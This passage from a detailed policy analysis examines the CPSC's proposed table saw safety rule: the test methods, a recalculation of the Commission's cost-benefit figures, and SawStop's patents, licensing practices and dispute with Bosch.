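Felder, a maker of industrial woodworking machines, developed a third design, the Preventative Contact System (PCS). It creates an electrical field around the blade and can react to a hand moving through the field before the blade touches skin. Two strong electromagnets normally hold the shaft that carries the blade. When the system senses a hand, it reverses the polarity so that the magnets repel each other and push the blade below the table within milliseconds. Felder offered the PCS only as an option on its most expensive sliding saw, at prices above $25,000. The Commission's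 account of how well the PCS performs relies on Felder's marketing.

### What the tests measured

To test such a system without cutting anyone, the Commission needed a stand-in for a finger and a definition of an acceptable cut. Both came largely from Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL's *Table Saw Hazard Study on Finger Injuries Due to Blade Contact* (2015) identified two critical quantities, the hand's approach speed and the depth at which a simple cut becomes a complex one. UL put that depth at 4 millimetres from the surface of the skin. Simple cuts generally heal without complications, while complex ones can damage nerves and arteries. The test probe represents the flesh under the outer layer of skin, so Commission staff subtracted that layer's 0.5 millimetres to get the 3.5 millimetre limit.

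The probe is a block of conductive silicone rubber wired to a circuit that imitates the electrical behaviour of a human body. A computer-controlled arm pushes it into the spinning blade at 1 metre per second, or 1 millimetre per millisecond. The cut will be too deep unless the blade has stopped or begun to drop within about three and a half milliseconds of contact.

Staff ran the test eleven times on a SawStop portable saw and eleven times on the Bosch, varying the electrical settings to represent different people and conditions. The SawStop cut the probe 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep, with an average of 2.4, and the Bosch cut it 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres deep, with an average of 2.2, so the two saws performed about equally well. These tests are the best evidence that AIM does what its makers claim, because neither maker ran them, but they covered only two models in laboratory conditions.

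After 2017, staff varied the test conditions on the SawStop. The depth of the cut increased linearly with blade height and with probe speed, so the 2023 proposal called for testing with the blade at its highest setting. Bosch had warned that building sites often lack a properly grounded outlet, but disconnecting the ground did not affect the SawStop's performance.

The hardest engineering question was whether AIM would fit the small, cheap saws that most people buy. SawStop's smallest saw, a 68-pound compact model, kept the cut below 3.5 millimetres. But the lightest bench saws on the market weigh about half as much, and many newer ones run on batteries. So staff took a 33-pound battery saw, added a light aluminium frame, fitted a standard SawStop brake cartridge and triggered it by remote control with the blade at full speed. The blade stopped completely, and the saw jumped about an inch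 but was not damaged.

The trial showed that a small saw can survive the jolt. It did not test whether the saw could detect a finger, and it involved no probe or measured cut. Staff reasoned that a battery strong enough to run the saw could also power the detection signal. That is plausible, but a manufacturer would still have had to design a working product and prove that it worked.

The manufacturers also criticised the test. Bosch and the Power Tool Institute said that a square probe touches the blade over a smaller area than a round finger would, which could delay detection and exaggerate the cut. Staff replied that the commenters had supplied no evidence of this, and that the proposal let manufacturers use a round probe anyway. The Institute's objection about speed was stronger. It wanted tests above 1 metre per second because faster hands suffer worse injuries. Staff considered this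 redundant because the depth of cut rises linearly with speed, but that also means a saw that passes the test will cut more deeply when a hand moves faster.

### Results outside the laboratory

The Commission relied on SawStop for evidence from real workshops. The company supplied data on more than 7,000 activations of its system, none of which had led to a severe injury. If those were a fair sample of all activations, the true rate of severe injury would almost certainly be below one in 2,000. But the company learns of an activation only if someone reports it, and an owner who lost a finger might contact a lawyer before telling the company. Some activations may also not have involved a hand, since wet wood can trigger the brake. A better test would compare the rates of hospital-treated injuries on saws with AIM and on similar saws without it.

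The figures for hand speed came from Gass himself, who told the Commission in 2012 that a hand was unlikely to approach the blade faster than 0.368 metres per second, with or without kickback. If so, the 1 metre per second test leaves a wide margin. Staff found some independent support in the special study, in which about 57 percent of the accidents did not involve the blade pulling the hand in. In nearly half of those, the victim had been reaching to do or get something.

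Staff took this to mean that the hands were moving slower than 1 metre per second. But elsewhere in the same notice, CPSC said that a hand may exceed the test speed when someone grabs for a falling workpiece or when kickback drags the hand into the blade. Adam Thull's lunge for a falling panel was an accident of the first kind. If the cut grows roughly in proportion to speed, a saw that cuts 2.4 millimetres in the test would cut nearly 5 at twice the speed. That could mean surgery on a nerve or tendon, but the victim would probably keep the finger.

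AIM leaves several other gaps:

- **A blade that isn't under power.** In the 2007–2008 survey, 5.5 percent of injuries happened with the motor off. In the 2014–2015 hospital records, 2.4 percent of blade-contact injuries involved a blade that was not in operation or that the user had just switched off.
- **Bypass mode.** Aluminium and very wet wood conduct electricity well enough to trigger the existing systems, so the saws let the user turn detection off. SawStop's saws turn it back on at the next start, but some people may bypass it when they have no need to.
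- **Kickback itself.** AIM does not keep the saw from throwing a board at the operator. It can only limit the damage if a hand then reaches the blade, so the riving knife is still necessary.

Woodworkers also warned that the device would make people careless. CPSC answered that a spinning blade remains frightening and that even a minor cut hurts, but admitted it could not predict how people would behave. A user who trusts the brake might, for example, remove the anti-kickback teeth and be injured by flying wood. The mechanism might also make light saws heavier and harder to carry, and some people might keep an old saw or use a different tool instead of buying a new saw.

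For the 2017 proposal, staff used a range of 70 to 90 percent for the share of blade-contact injury costs that AIM would eliminate. The Commission later assumed 90 percent, which it called conservative, though it had too little information to measure the gaps precisely. The laboratory results make a large effect very likely for an ordinary slip of the hand, but the 90 percent figure is a judgement based partly on SawStop's data.

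### Whether the rule was written for one product

The proposed rule was a performance standard, so it let manufacturers choose the method of detection and a suitable test probe. Consumer Reports (2024), which tests products and had joined Pittle's objection to the guard finding, supported this freedom because it would let manufacturers develop their own innovations.

The evidence partly rebuts the charge that the rule would simply have forced manufacturers to buy from SawStop. The depth limit came from UL's research on finger wounds, and the Bosch saw passed the staff's test as comfortably as the SawStop did. Felder's design, which appeared after the 2017 proposal, suggests that engineers could develop other methods. A rule that specified an aluminium brake would have excluded both the Bosch and Felder designs.

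But a performance standard does not create competitors. In 2023 SawStop was the only company with active injury mitigation (AIM) on every saw it sold, and the only alternative on the American market cost more than a car. The Power Tool Institute argued that other detection methods existed only in theory. The Commission hoped a three-year delay before the rule took effect would give manufacturers time to develop alternatives, but acknowledged that existing suppliers might have considerable market power in the meantime.

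The speed used in the test also affects who can compete. A saw would have more than nine milliseconds to react before the cut reached 3.5 millimetres at Gass's figure of 0.368 metres per second, but only 3.5 milliseconds at the test speed of 1 metre per second. The faster test protects more people, but it also excludes slower and perhaps cheaper devices that would be adequate for the accidents Gass described. UL's proposals had used the same speed, so there is no sign that SawStop chose it to keep rivals out. But if Gass was right about how fast hands move, the Commission could have considered a less demanding test, which might have allowed more devices and weakened SawStop's hold on the market.

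## Recalculating the costs and benefits

In 2023 the Commission estimated that the table saw rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The Commission published its inputs, so anyone can repeat most of the calculation. It contains one error that inflates the range by 12 to 15 percent, and some smaller ones. None of these errors makes the costs larger than the benefits. Two assumptions affect the estimate far more than the errors do. One is the dollar value assigned to pain, and the other is the Commission's view that the modular blade guard had not reduced injuries.

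### The price of an injury

The Commission's Injury Cost Model adds up medical costs, lost work, and pain and suffering. Lost work includes housework, the time relatives lose, and the employer's cost of rearranging schedules. The averages below are in 2021 dollars.

| First treatment | Medical | Lost work | Pain and suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or clinic | $705 | $1,982 | $21,970 | $24,657 |
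| Emergency department | $2,206 | $1,894 | $30,211 | $34,311 |
| Hospital, admitted through emergency | $18,548 | $197,213 | $308,001 | $523,761 |
| Hospital, admitted directly | $18,999 | $208,590 | $333,386 | $560,975 |

The 49,176 injuries in 2017 cost a total of $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 each. Amputations made up 9.1 percent of the injuries but 55.3 percent of the cost.

The Commission's estimates of this cost have changed a lot. When CPSC announced its advance notice in 2011, it estimated the cost at $2.36 billion a year for 67,300 injuries, or about $35,000 each. The 2017 proposal put it at $4.06 billion for 54,800 injuries, or about $74,000 each. Inflation explains only a small part of that increase, so most of it probably reflects changes in the model or in the mix of injuries staff entered. The $3.97 billion figure also comes from a model, and a different version could change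 it substantially.

### The calculation for one bench saw

Bench saw injuries cost $2.198 billion in 2017, and Americans had about 5.35 million bench saws in use, which works out to $411 per saw per year. Staff assumed that a bench saw lasts ten years and discounted future costs at 3 percent a year, so $411 a year from now counts as $399 today. Over ten years, the discounted injury costs come to $3,503 per saw. A rule that prevented every injury would save that full amount, and at the assumed effectiveness of 90 percent, the benefit is $3,153 per saw.

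The mandate also has three costs. Saws cost more to make. Owners have to replace parts after the brake fires, which staff priced at about $14 a year, or $118 over the saw's life. And some people decide against buying a saw at the higher price.

| Per bench saw | Low-cost case | High-cost case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $193 | $651 |
| Replacement parts | $118 | $98 |
| Lost consumer surplus | $26 | $462 |
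| Total cost | $338 | $1,210 |
| Benefit at 90% effectiveness | $3,153 | $3,153 |
| Net benefit | $2,815 | $1,943 |

Replacement parts should cost the same in both columns. The $98 is the Commission's $749 subtotal minus $651, and it fits a 7 percent discount rate, so staff seem to have mixed two rates. The error understates the high-end cost by about $20. The notice also has a misprint: the text gives $388 where the table has $338.

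By these numbers, AIM could fall well short of eliminating all injury costs and still pay for itself on a bench saw. It would need to eliminate 35 percent of them at the high-end estimate of the device's cost, or 10 percent at the low-end estimate.

### Buyers who give up on a saw

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer is willing to pay and the price. Someone who would pay up to $400 for a $250 saw gains $150 by buying it. If the rule raises the price to $475, that person goes without and loses the $150. People who still buy the saw pay the higher price, but the calculation already includes their loss as manufacturing cost.

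Staff assumed that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, so the surplus loss is half the price rise multiplied by the number of lost sales. In the low-cost case, the rule would end 97,917 bench saw sales a year, and the surplus loss is $11.02 million. That implies a price rise of about $225, which is $32 more than the manufacturing cost. The high-cost case implies the same $32 difference, which is probably an allowance for a patent licence fee.

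The Commission expected combined sales of all three types to fall by 17 to 50 percent, or 110,800 to 329,900 saws a year. Bench saws would account for most of the loss because they are cheap, so a given price increase is a much larger share of their price. The Commission did not put a dollar figure on injuries to people who would use older saws or other tools instead.

The analysis does not count licence fees as a cost. A royalty moves money from saw buyers to the patent owner without using up or creating resources for society as a whole. Economists call this a transfer, and cost-benefit analyses normally leave transfers out. As a result, the analysis can show a large net benefit however high the fee is, except to the extent that a higher fee drives away more buyers. Since a German company owned the patents by 2023, one could argue that fees paid abroad are a real loss to Americans. But CPSC's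 *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019) repeats an estimate of $30 million to $35 million a year in fees, so counting them would hardly change a total of more than $1 billion.

Supporters of the rule have sometimes made the opposite mistake. The National Consumers League's *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) gives the total cost to consumers as $30 million to $35 million a year, and the added cost of a bench saw as $37 to $57. That total is the same as the staff's estimate of licence fees alone. The Commission estimated that the rule would cost $208 million to $401 million a year, excluding those fees.

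### All three types, and the error in the total

Staff calculated the annual total by multiplying the net benefit per saw by the number of saws they expected manufacturers to sell under the rule. But the final table uses benefits of $3,503 for a bench saw, $5,750 for a contractor saw and $12,865 for a cabinet saw, which are the figures for a device that prevents every injury. The Commission had just explained why it assumed the device would prevent 90 percent of them. Using the 90 percent figures gives the following results.

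| | Bench | Contractor | Cabinet | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per saw at 90% | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 | – |
| Cost per saw | $338–$1,210 | $531–$1,376 | $576–$1,276 | – |
| Annual sales under the rule | 219,769–419,083 | 55,115–69,902 | 46,242–51,187 | 321,126–540,173 |
| Net benefit, as published | $504m–$1,327m | $241m–$365m | $536m–$629m | $1.28bn–$2.32bn |
| Net benefit, recalculated | $427m–$1,180m | $209m–$325m | $476m–$563m | $1.11bn–$2.07bn |

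The corrected range of $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion is recalculated from the Commission's inputs and does not appear in its notice. The uncorrected upper figure was widely repeated, and one commissioner cited it in a public statement, CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule* (2023).

The yearly total is the value, over their whole lives, of the saws that manufacturers would sell in one year, not the value of injuries avoided during the rule's first twelve months, when most people would still be using older saws. Miller and Yarborough (2017), in *Public Interest Comment on The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Proposed Rule*, a submission from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, objected that saws without AIM would remain in use for more than ten years. That doesn't affect the net benefit, which counts only new saws, but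 it is a fair objection to the Commission's statement that the rule would prevent or mitigate 49,176 injuries a year, because that could happen only after AIM saws had replaced all the others.

The cabinet saw figure is suspect for another reason. Cabinet saws accounted for 9.1 percent of the injuries, or about 4,500, and $1.1 billion of the cost. That is about $246,000 per injury, compared with about $73,000 for a bench saw and $46,000 for a contractor saw. Cabinet saw injuries may be that much worse, but a few hospital admissions in a small sample could also produce the difference, because an admission costs about fifteen times as much as an ordinary emergency visit in the model. Cabinet saws account for between a quarter and two-fifths of the corrected net benefit, and for nearly all of it in the less favourable cases.

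The Commission also tested the result at 70 percent effectiveness and reported net benefits of "$272.92 per bench saw", with similar amounts for the other types. These figures are totals in millions of dollars for the high-cost case, and they add up to $776 million a year. A reader who took the label literally would think the rule far less valuable than the Commission had calculated.

### Which side supplied which number

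The low and high cases for bench saws closely match the two sides of the dispute, because SawStop supplied the low estimate of the price increase and the Power Tool Institute supplied the high one. For contractor and cabinet saws, the low figure of $321 came from another manufacturer, which expected the price of one model to rise by about 30 percent, including royalties. A cost study that CPSC (2016) commissioned from the consultancy Industrial Economics relied on a limited number of interviews with manufacturers, so nearly all the cost data came from companies with a stake in the outcome.

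| Input | SawStop | Power Tool Institute | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise per bench saw, before royalties | $150 at most | $100–$800 | $193 and $651, in 2021 dollars |
| Redesign and tooling | $200,000 for its first contractor/cabinet saw; $700,000 for its first bench saw | $2m–$10m per manufacturer | Included in the price rise |
| How often the brake fires | Once in 9 years | More than once a year | Once in 9 years |
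| Replacement parts per year | – | $36 | $14 |
| Life of a bench saw | – | 7.5 years | 10 years |

SawStop also told the Commission in 2012 that the system added about $58 to the cost of its saws. Another company put the parts at $74, which gives SawStop's figure some support. Staff used both numbers in their analysis of small firms, but based the low-end case on the larger $150 price rise. Using $58 instead would have raised the net benefit of a bench saw by about 5 percent.

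Gass gave a similar estimate in 2013, listing $20 for the cartridge, $10 for a modified arbor (the shaft that holds the blade), $20 for the switch box and $5 for cables. The Power Tool Institute objected that the list left out new and strengthened parts in SawStop's saw, and asked why, if the device cost so little, Gass had not added it to a cheap saw. It pointed out that SawStop's compact saw started at $899 when comparable saws cost $150 to $400, and predicted that a mandate would raise bench saw prices by $900 to $1,000.

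The gap in retail prices is a poor measure of cost, because SawStop had no competitor selling a similar saw and could charge more as a result. But the Institute's figure is a useful stress test. If the whole $950 rise were a real cost, about 80 percent of bench saw sales would disappear under the Commission's straight-line assumption, and the remaining sales would bring a net benefit of only about $20 million a year. The case for including bench saws therefore depends on the true cost being well below the retail gap.

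The choice between the two estimates the Commission used matters less than the dispute suggests. Using the Institute's figure instead of SawStop's, along with the high-end figures for larger saws, cuts the corrected total from $2.07 billion to $1.11 billion. For bench saws, about half the extra cost per saw is consumer surplus lost through the predicted fall in sales, and the rest comes from the device.

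The $651 itself looks too high. Reaching it from $450, the midpoint of the Institute's range, requires a 45 percent rise in prices, but staff applied only a 25 percent rise to larger saws, converting $800 into $1,002. At 25 percent, the midpoint becomes about $564 and the total cost per bench saw falls from $1,210 to roughly $980. Correcting this error would favor the rule, adding about $130 million a year to the bottom of the range.

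The disagreement over replacement parts also matters less than it appears to. The Institute's figure of $36 a year would add about $190 to the lifetime cost of a bench saw. The Commission wrote that this could reduce the net benefit to −$270.24 per bench saw, which can't be right, since subtracting $190 from $1,943 leaves more than $1,700. Even if the brake fired once a year and each activation cost $210, the top of the Institute's price range, the total cost would be about $2,900 in the high-cost case, still below the $3,153 benefit. If the saw stopped for no reason every few months, the cost could exceed the benefit.

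A shorter saw life doesn't help the opponents' case either. If bench saws last 7.5 years, fewer of them are in use, so the same number of injuries is spread over fewer saws. Each saw then has a higher injury cost per year, but for fewer years, and the two effects nearly cancel. The Commission found that the net benefit rose slightly.

### Without pain and suffering

Pain and suffering make up 69 percent of the injury costs, and the Commission estimated them from jury awards in product liability cases. Miller and Yarborough gave two reasons to think this overstates the harm. First, juries award damages against a defendant they have found liable, but most table saw injuries probably result from the user's own error, and people tend to object less to risks they feel they control. Second, jury awards leave out cases that settle. In 1976 and 1977, 77 percent of product liability cases settled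 out of court, and those settlements paid less for pain and suffering.

The second reason is stronger. A severed finger hurts just as much if the person was careless, although people might pay less to avoid a risk they believe they can manage. In its 2023 notice, the Commission defended the method only in general terms. It argued that intangible losses are hard to measure but usually make up the largest part of an injury's cost, so an analysis has to include them.

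If the analysis left them out altogether, and the 69 percent share applied equally to every type of saw, the benefit of a bench saw would fall from $3,153 to $977. That is still more than the low-end cost of $338, but $233 less than the high-end cost. The total net benefit for all types would range from about $68 million to $497 million a year. The low end is positive only because of cabinet saws. If an injury on a cabinet saw cost no more than the average injury, the low end would be a net loss of about $43 million.

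Leaving out all pain and suffering is too severe a test, since the harm of losing a finger goes beyond hospital bills and missed wages. Counting 11 percent of the Commission's figure for pain and suffering would bring the high-cost bench saw back to break-even. The critics may well be right that jury awards are too generous, but the awards would have to be too high by a factor of nine to reverse the result.

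### If the modular guard works

The Commission's calculation spreads 2017 injuries evenly over all the saws in use that year, old and new. But a rule would apply only to new saws, which come with the modular guard. If the special study's risk ratio of 7.19 was right, AIM would prevent far fewer injuries on those saws than the calculation assumes. The staff conceded in 2019 that this would "substantially" reduce the net benefits.

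The size of the reduction follows from the study's own figures. Staff estimated that 3.9 million of 6.9 million saws had the modular guard. Taking the risk on those saws as 1, the average risk across all saws is:

(3.9 × 1 + 3.0 × 7.19) / 6.9 = 3.69

A new saw therefore has 1/3.69, or about 27 percent, of the average risk. The benefit of AIM on a new bench saw falls from $3,153 to about $850, which is between the low-end cost of $338 and the high-end cost of $1,210. Across all three saw types, the net benefit ranges from about $9 million to $408 million a year.

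This calculation makes several simplifying assumptions. It applies one risk ratio to every type of saw, ignores injuries where the type of guard was unknown, and assumes that injuries are equally severe with either guard. It also uses the same share of modular guards for every type of saw, which affects the result a good deal. The Power Tool Institute put the share at 80 percent for bench saws in 2017. (The Commission described this as a share of saws sold, but it makes more sense as a share of saws in use, because practically every new saw had the guard by 2010.) If 80 percent of bench saws have the modular guard, the average bench saw is already fairly safe, a new one has 45 percent of the average risk, and the benefit is about $1,400, which exceeds even the high-end cost.

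Commission staff ran their own version in Tab A of the 2023 briefing package. The Commission summarised the result in one sentence of the notice, writing that benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive". The recalculation agrees with that conclusion, but it is much weaker than the headline estimate of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion, which appeared in the opening pages.

Given the flat injury trend, the $850 figure is probably too low. Still, if the guard worked as well as the study suggested and the analysis also left out pain and suffering, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits in both cost cases, by about $17 million to $274 million a year.

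The Power Tool Institute cites an outside expert review that estimated a loss of $388.3 million a year. According to the Institute, the review found that injury costs were at least 50 percent lower than the Commission's estimate, and that the Commission had understated the costs of compliance and of higher prices by 60 to 80 percent. The second claim is ambiguous. If it means true costs are 80 percent higher than the Commission's high-end figures, there is still a gain of about $35 million a year after halving the benefits, assuming the Commission's predicted sales. If it means the Commission counted only 20 to 40 percent of the true costs, the loss is at least $245 million. So the review's result requires costs several times those in the Commission's high case, which already used the Institute's price estimates.

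### Weight and portability

The Commission did not put a dollar value on some costs. Miller and Yarborough complained that the lightest saws would have to at least double in weight, which would slow down people who carry them around a building site. The Commission accepted that some saws might get heavier but did not estimate what the slower work would cost.

The extra weight would have to cost the owner about $228 a year to cancel the net benefit of $1,943 in the high-cost case. That seems very unlikely for a hobbyist who moves the saw twice a year. For a carpenter who moves the saw every working day, $228 a year is less than a dollar a day, and a few minutes of extra work would cost more than that. But the carpenter also cuts far more wood than the average owner and presumably faces a higher risk of injury. Without data on hours of use, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

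### Small manufacturers and the missing alternatives

Seven of the 23 companies that supplied table saws to the American market in 2023 were small. Federal law requires an agency to analyse how a proposed rule would affect such companies. The Commission expected most of them to pay a competitor to license an AIM system, because developing their own would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and perhaps several million. Those that could not get acceptable terms would probably leave the table saw market.

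Redesigning a saw would cost $100,000 to $700,000 per model and take one to three years. Industry representatives repeated that range in testimony, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Table Saw Standard Would Cost Manufacturers*. The cost per saw would be much higher for a small company. One that sells 2,000 saws a year and wants to recover $700,000 in five years would have to add $70 to the price of each saw, while one that sells 50,000 would have to add less than $3. But table saws brought in only about 1 to 8 percent of revenue at the small companies that gave figures, so leaving the market would hurt most of them without putting them out of business.

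The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), an independent office in the Small Business Administration that comments on federal rules, told the Commission that this analysis was deficient. It objected that the Commission had left out the cost of a licence, although staff knew of a likely royalty rate and had mentioned it elsewhere in the briefing package. It also said that small businesses that buy saws would pay up to $285 to $700 more for a bench saw and $450 to $1,000 more for a larger one. It complained that the Commission had listed alternatives to the rule without calculating what each would cost or achieve.

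The complaint about licence fees is sound. Treating royalties as transfers is correct for society as a whole, but small manufacturers have to pay them, so an analysis of small manufacturers should count them. The Commission had answered the office's 2017 comments by saying it hoped competing technologies would emerge, and had told other commenters that it had no power to license patents or control prices. Staff recommended no changes in response to those comments. The Commission withdrew the rule without issuing the final analysis, where it would have had to answer the 2024 letter.

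The complaint about alternatives can be tested with the Commission's own numbers. The Commission had considered exempting contractor and cabinet saws, which most small manufacturers sell, but objected that this would leave more than a third of the injuries unaddressed. The Office of Advocacy suggested exempting portable saws instead, saying that most accidents seemed to happen on large stationary ones. The 2017 special study contradicts this, attributing about 61 percent of injuries to bench saws. A better argument for exempting portable saws is that, for bench saws, the costs come closest to the benefits.

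| Net benefit per year, recalculated | Rule covers all saws | Bench saws only | Contractor and cabinet saws only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM 90% effective | $1,113m–$2,067m | $427m–$1,180m | $686m–$888m |
| Same, without pain and suffering | $68m–$497m | −$51m–$268m | $120m–$229m |
| Same, with pain and suffering, if the modular guard cuts risk sevenfold | $9m–$408m | −$78m–$216m | $87m–$192m |

On the Commission's main assumptions, a rule covering every saw is clearly best. Under either of the less favourable assumptions, a rule for the larger saws alone does better than the full rule if costs are high, and it never shows a loss. It would also exempt the cheap saws that four in five buyers choose. But most of its benefit comes from the doubtful figure for cabinet saws, and some buyers might switch from a protected contractor saw to an unprotected bench saw. It also wouldn't spare most small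 manufacturers, because they sell the larger types.

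## What the maker stood to gain from the mandate

The Commission's cost-benefit analysis left out licence fees, but they have to be counted when judging the patent owner's own request for a mandate. SawStop could profit from a mandate by collecting royalties on its rivals' saws, or by refusing them licences and taking their customers. Its patents determined how far it could do either, and its promises about them changed over the years.

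### Who refused whom

Each side says it wanted a deal and the other did not. In WYSO's *If Table Saws Can Be Safer, Why Aren't They* (2011), Gass said the big toolmakers had looked at his device and replied that "safety doesn't sell". Hackaday (2017) reports that he never wanted to be in the tool business and attributed much of the resistance to fear of lawsuits. The Power Tool Institute blames SawStop's demands, which it says included 8 percent of the retail value of every saw with the device and "onerous" terms unrelated to safety.

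The dates reconcile most of this. Until SawStop began selling its own saw in November 2004, a licence could only bring it money, but after that every licensee would also be a competitor. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) quotes a comment to the Commission from Stanley Black & Decker, a large toolmaker, which says that Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi each asked for a licence in 2009 and that SawStop refused because it feared losing sales of its own saws. The comment also says SawStop had been turning down Grizzly, another saw manufacturer, since 2002, which fits the pattern less well because SawStop was not yet selling saws then.

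Grizzly put some of its correspondence with SawStop in the public docket. In July 2011 Gass wrote that SawStop had to protect its business and earn a return for its investors. He added that if Grizzly was serious about a licence, it should encourage the Commission to adopt a new standard as soon as possible. In September he wrote that Grizzly's royalties would come to less than SawStop could earn by selling the same number of saws itself. He said a mandate would change that, and SawStop would then offer licences to all manufacturers without discrimination. Grizzly chose which letters to submit, but Gass states his reasoning explicitly in them. The Power Tool Institute quotes a court document in which Gass said SawStop had "declined various offers" in recent years.

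By 2011 SawStop was holding back licences and telling at least one applicant to support the mandate if it wanted a licence. In public, Gass was still describing the earlier period, when toolmakers had turned him down. That May he brought a firefighter with a mutilated hand and three other injured people to Washington to plead with lawmakers and regulators. Roll Call's *Inventor, Wounded Allies Push Saw Safety* (2011) reported that he had turned to the government when the toolmakers "didn't bite". A reader would have concluded that only a rule could put the device on other companies' saws, although licences from SawStop might have put it on some of them without one.

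Gass's letters make commercial sense. If, to use invented numbers, SawStop earned $200 on each saw it sold and $40 on each saw it licensed, then without a mandate licensing would raise its profit only if fewer than one in five licensed saws replaced a SawStop sale. The share could easily be higher, because the people who would buy a licensed saw already want a brake. Under a mandate, most licensed saws would go to people who would never have paid extra for a brake, so SawStop would collect the fees while losing few sales.

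But a mandate would also make it more profitable for SawStop to refuse licences, because a customer who could no longer buy a Grizzly would have to buy from SawStop or its licensees. SawStop would have the most to gain from breaking its promise to license when its competitors depended on that promise most.

### Patents on a result

According to a 2016 staff count cited in Feldman (2023), Gass had filed more than 140 patent applications and held more than 100 issued patents on the technology. The Power Tool Institute puts the number still active at about 75. Many patents cover details that no competitor needs, so the count matters much less than whether a saw could pass the Commission's test without using any of Gass's.

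A patent's claims define what others may not make, use or sell without permission. If a claim describes an aluminium block that jams the blade's teeth, a competitor can stop the blade some other way. But a claim to any saw that detects a person and reacts within a few milliseconds covers almost everything that could pass the test. A performance standard lets manufacturers choose how to meet it, and a patent that broad removes the choice. The Institute says some of SawStop's patents are this broad. Its example is patent 8,061,245, which expires in 2026 and, on the Institute's reading, covers using the blade's angular momentum to help pull it below the table. That could cover many retracting designs, though the reading is an opponent's and not a court's.

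Commission staff answered that engineers could detect a hand by heat, camera or ultrasound. That does not show that a company could sell such a saw without infringing a patent. The Institute says the Commission never analysed the patent question for the Felder system, its main example of an alternative.

Two remarks attributed to Gass bear on what he intended. In one, he said SawStop had "tried to patent everything that we could" so that manufacturers could not use the technology without its licence. Stanley Black & Decker put this remark in the docket by quoting it in its comment on the 2023 proposal, which is Stuart's source for it. Stanley was arguing for limits on SawStop's patents, and the passage does not give the date or occasion of the remark. In the other, as paraphrased by the Power Tool Institute, Gass told the commissioners to assume that no manufacturer could introduce injury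 mitigation without infringing his patents.

Opponents reported both remarks, and neither shows much beyond ordinary ambition in a patent attorney whose main asset was an invention. The second is more interesting because by 2017, according to Adler, SawStop disputed that its technology was the only way to comply. The belief that a company's patents are unavoidable helps it find licensees but weakens its case for a mandate.

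In 2014, UL was considering AIM requirements for its voluntary standard and asked SawStop which patent claims would be essential to meeting them. According to the Institute, SawStop declined to say and reserved all its rights. Adler later observed that, as far as he knew, no standards body had declared the patents essential, but given SawStop's response to UL, that is weak evidence that they weren't.

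### The Bosch saw

On 16 July 2015 SawStop asked the US International Trade Commission to block imports of the Bosch REAXX, the rival portable saw with AIM. The commission can ban imports that infringe American patents. Its *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof* (2019) records that SawStop asserted six patents and withdrew two. An administrative law judge found that Bosch infringed two of the remaining four. The Power Tool Institute's website wrongly says Bosch infringed all six. On 27 January 2017 the commission banned imports of the infringing saws and cartridges for the rest of the patents' lives. It also ordered Bosch's American company to stop selling the stock it had already imported.

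Bosch avoided infringing two patents but still lost its market, because the patent owner needs to win on only one. If a competitor had a 90 percent chance of avoiding infringement on each of ten patents, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding infringement on all ten would be about 35 percent (0.9^10). The Power Tool Institute estimates that a suit costs each side at least $7 million to $10 million, and one of the small manufacturers in the Commission's analysis had revenue of $15 million a year.

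Before issuing a ban, the trade commission has to consider public health, competition and consumers. It accepted that AIM can save people from serious injury and that the public therefore had an interest in being able to buy it. But it found that SawStop's portable saw was a reasonable substitute for Bosch's. SawStop also submitted a declaration that its supplier could double production within two weeks.

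SawStop also argued that a ban would do little harm to competition, because saws with AIM were a small part of the market and the large companies would go on selling saws without it. Meanwhile, SawStop was petitioning a different agency to outlaw the saws without AIM. Both requests were lawful, but the argument about competition would no longer have held under the mandate, because anyone who could not buy a Bosch would have had to buy from SawStop or a company it permitted to compete.

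SawStop and Bosch settled in August 2018 on secret terms. Feldman noted that Bosch then seemed to have left the American market for such saws entirely, and that it said in 2020 it had no current plans to return. The two patents have since expired, according to the Power Tool Institute, and CPSC found Bosch still absent in 2023. By then something else was keeping it away, possibly a term of the settlement, another SawStop patent, or poor demand for a bench saw that Bosch had priced at $1,499.

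### How large the prize was

In the 2003 petition, Gass and his partners pledged to charge no more than 8 percent of the wholesale price of any saw that used their technology. In 2017 staff calculated that fee in dollars, and Adler reported the results. The last column shows the wholesale price that staff must have assumed, which is the fee divided by 8 percent.

| Type of saw | Fee per saw | Implied wholesale price |
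|---|---|---|
| Bench | $37–$57 | $463–$713 |
| Contractor | $99–$136 | $1,238–$1,700 |
| Cabinet | $187–$223 | $2,338–$2,788 |

Staff estimated that fees to SawStop would total $30 million to $35 million a year. Multiplying the same fees by the sales forecast in the 2023 proposal gives $30 million to $32 million, which supports that estimate. Both totals include fees on SawStop's own saws, which the company would be paying to itself.

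The corrected net benefit of the rule is $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion a year, roughly 30 to 70 times the annual patent fees. A buyer of a bench saw would give up less than 3 percent of the saw's net benefit in fees. The fees would still have been substantial for a specialist company, totaling $180 million to $210 million if the rule had taken effect in 2027 and the important patents had lasted until 2033.

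If the modular guard works as well as the 2017 special study suggested, the rule's net benefit could be as low as about $9 million a year, including SawStop's gain. If SawStop gained $30 million, everyone else together would be about $21 million worse off.

These figures also assume that SawStop would keep its word. The Commission's demand model can be used to estimate roughly what it could have charged otherwise. In the low-cost case, AIM adds $193 to the price of a bench saw, and each dollar of price increase reduces annual sales by about 435 from a base of 517,000. Annual sales are therefore 517,000 − 435 × (193 + fee), and fee income is sales multiplied by the fee. Income peaks at a fee of about $498.

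| Fee per bench saw | Bench saws sold per year | Fee income per year |
|---|---|---|
| $37 | 417,000 | $15 million |
| $57 | 408,000 | $23 million |
| $498 | 216,000 | $108 million |

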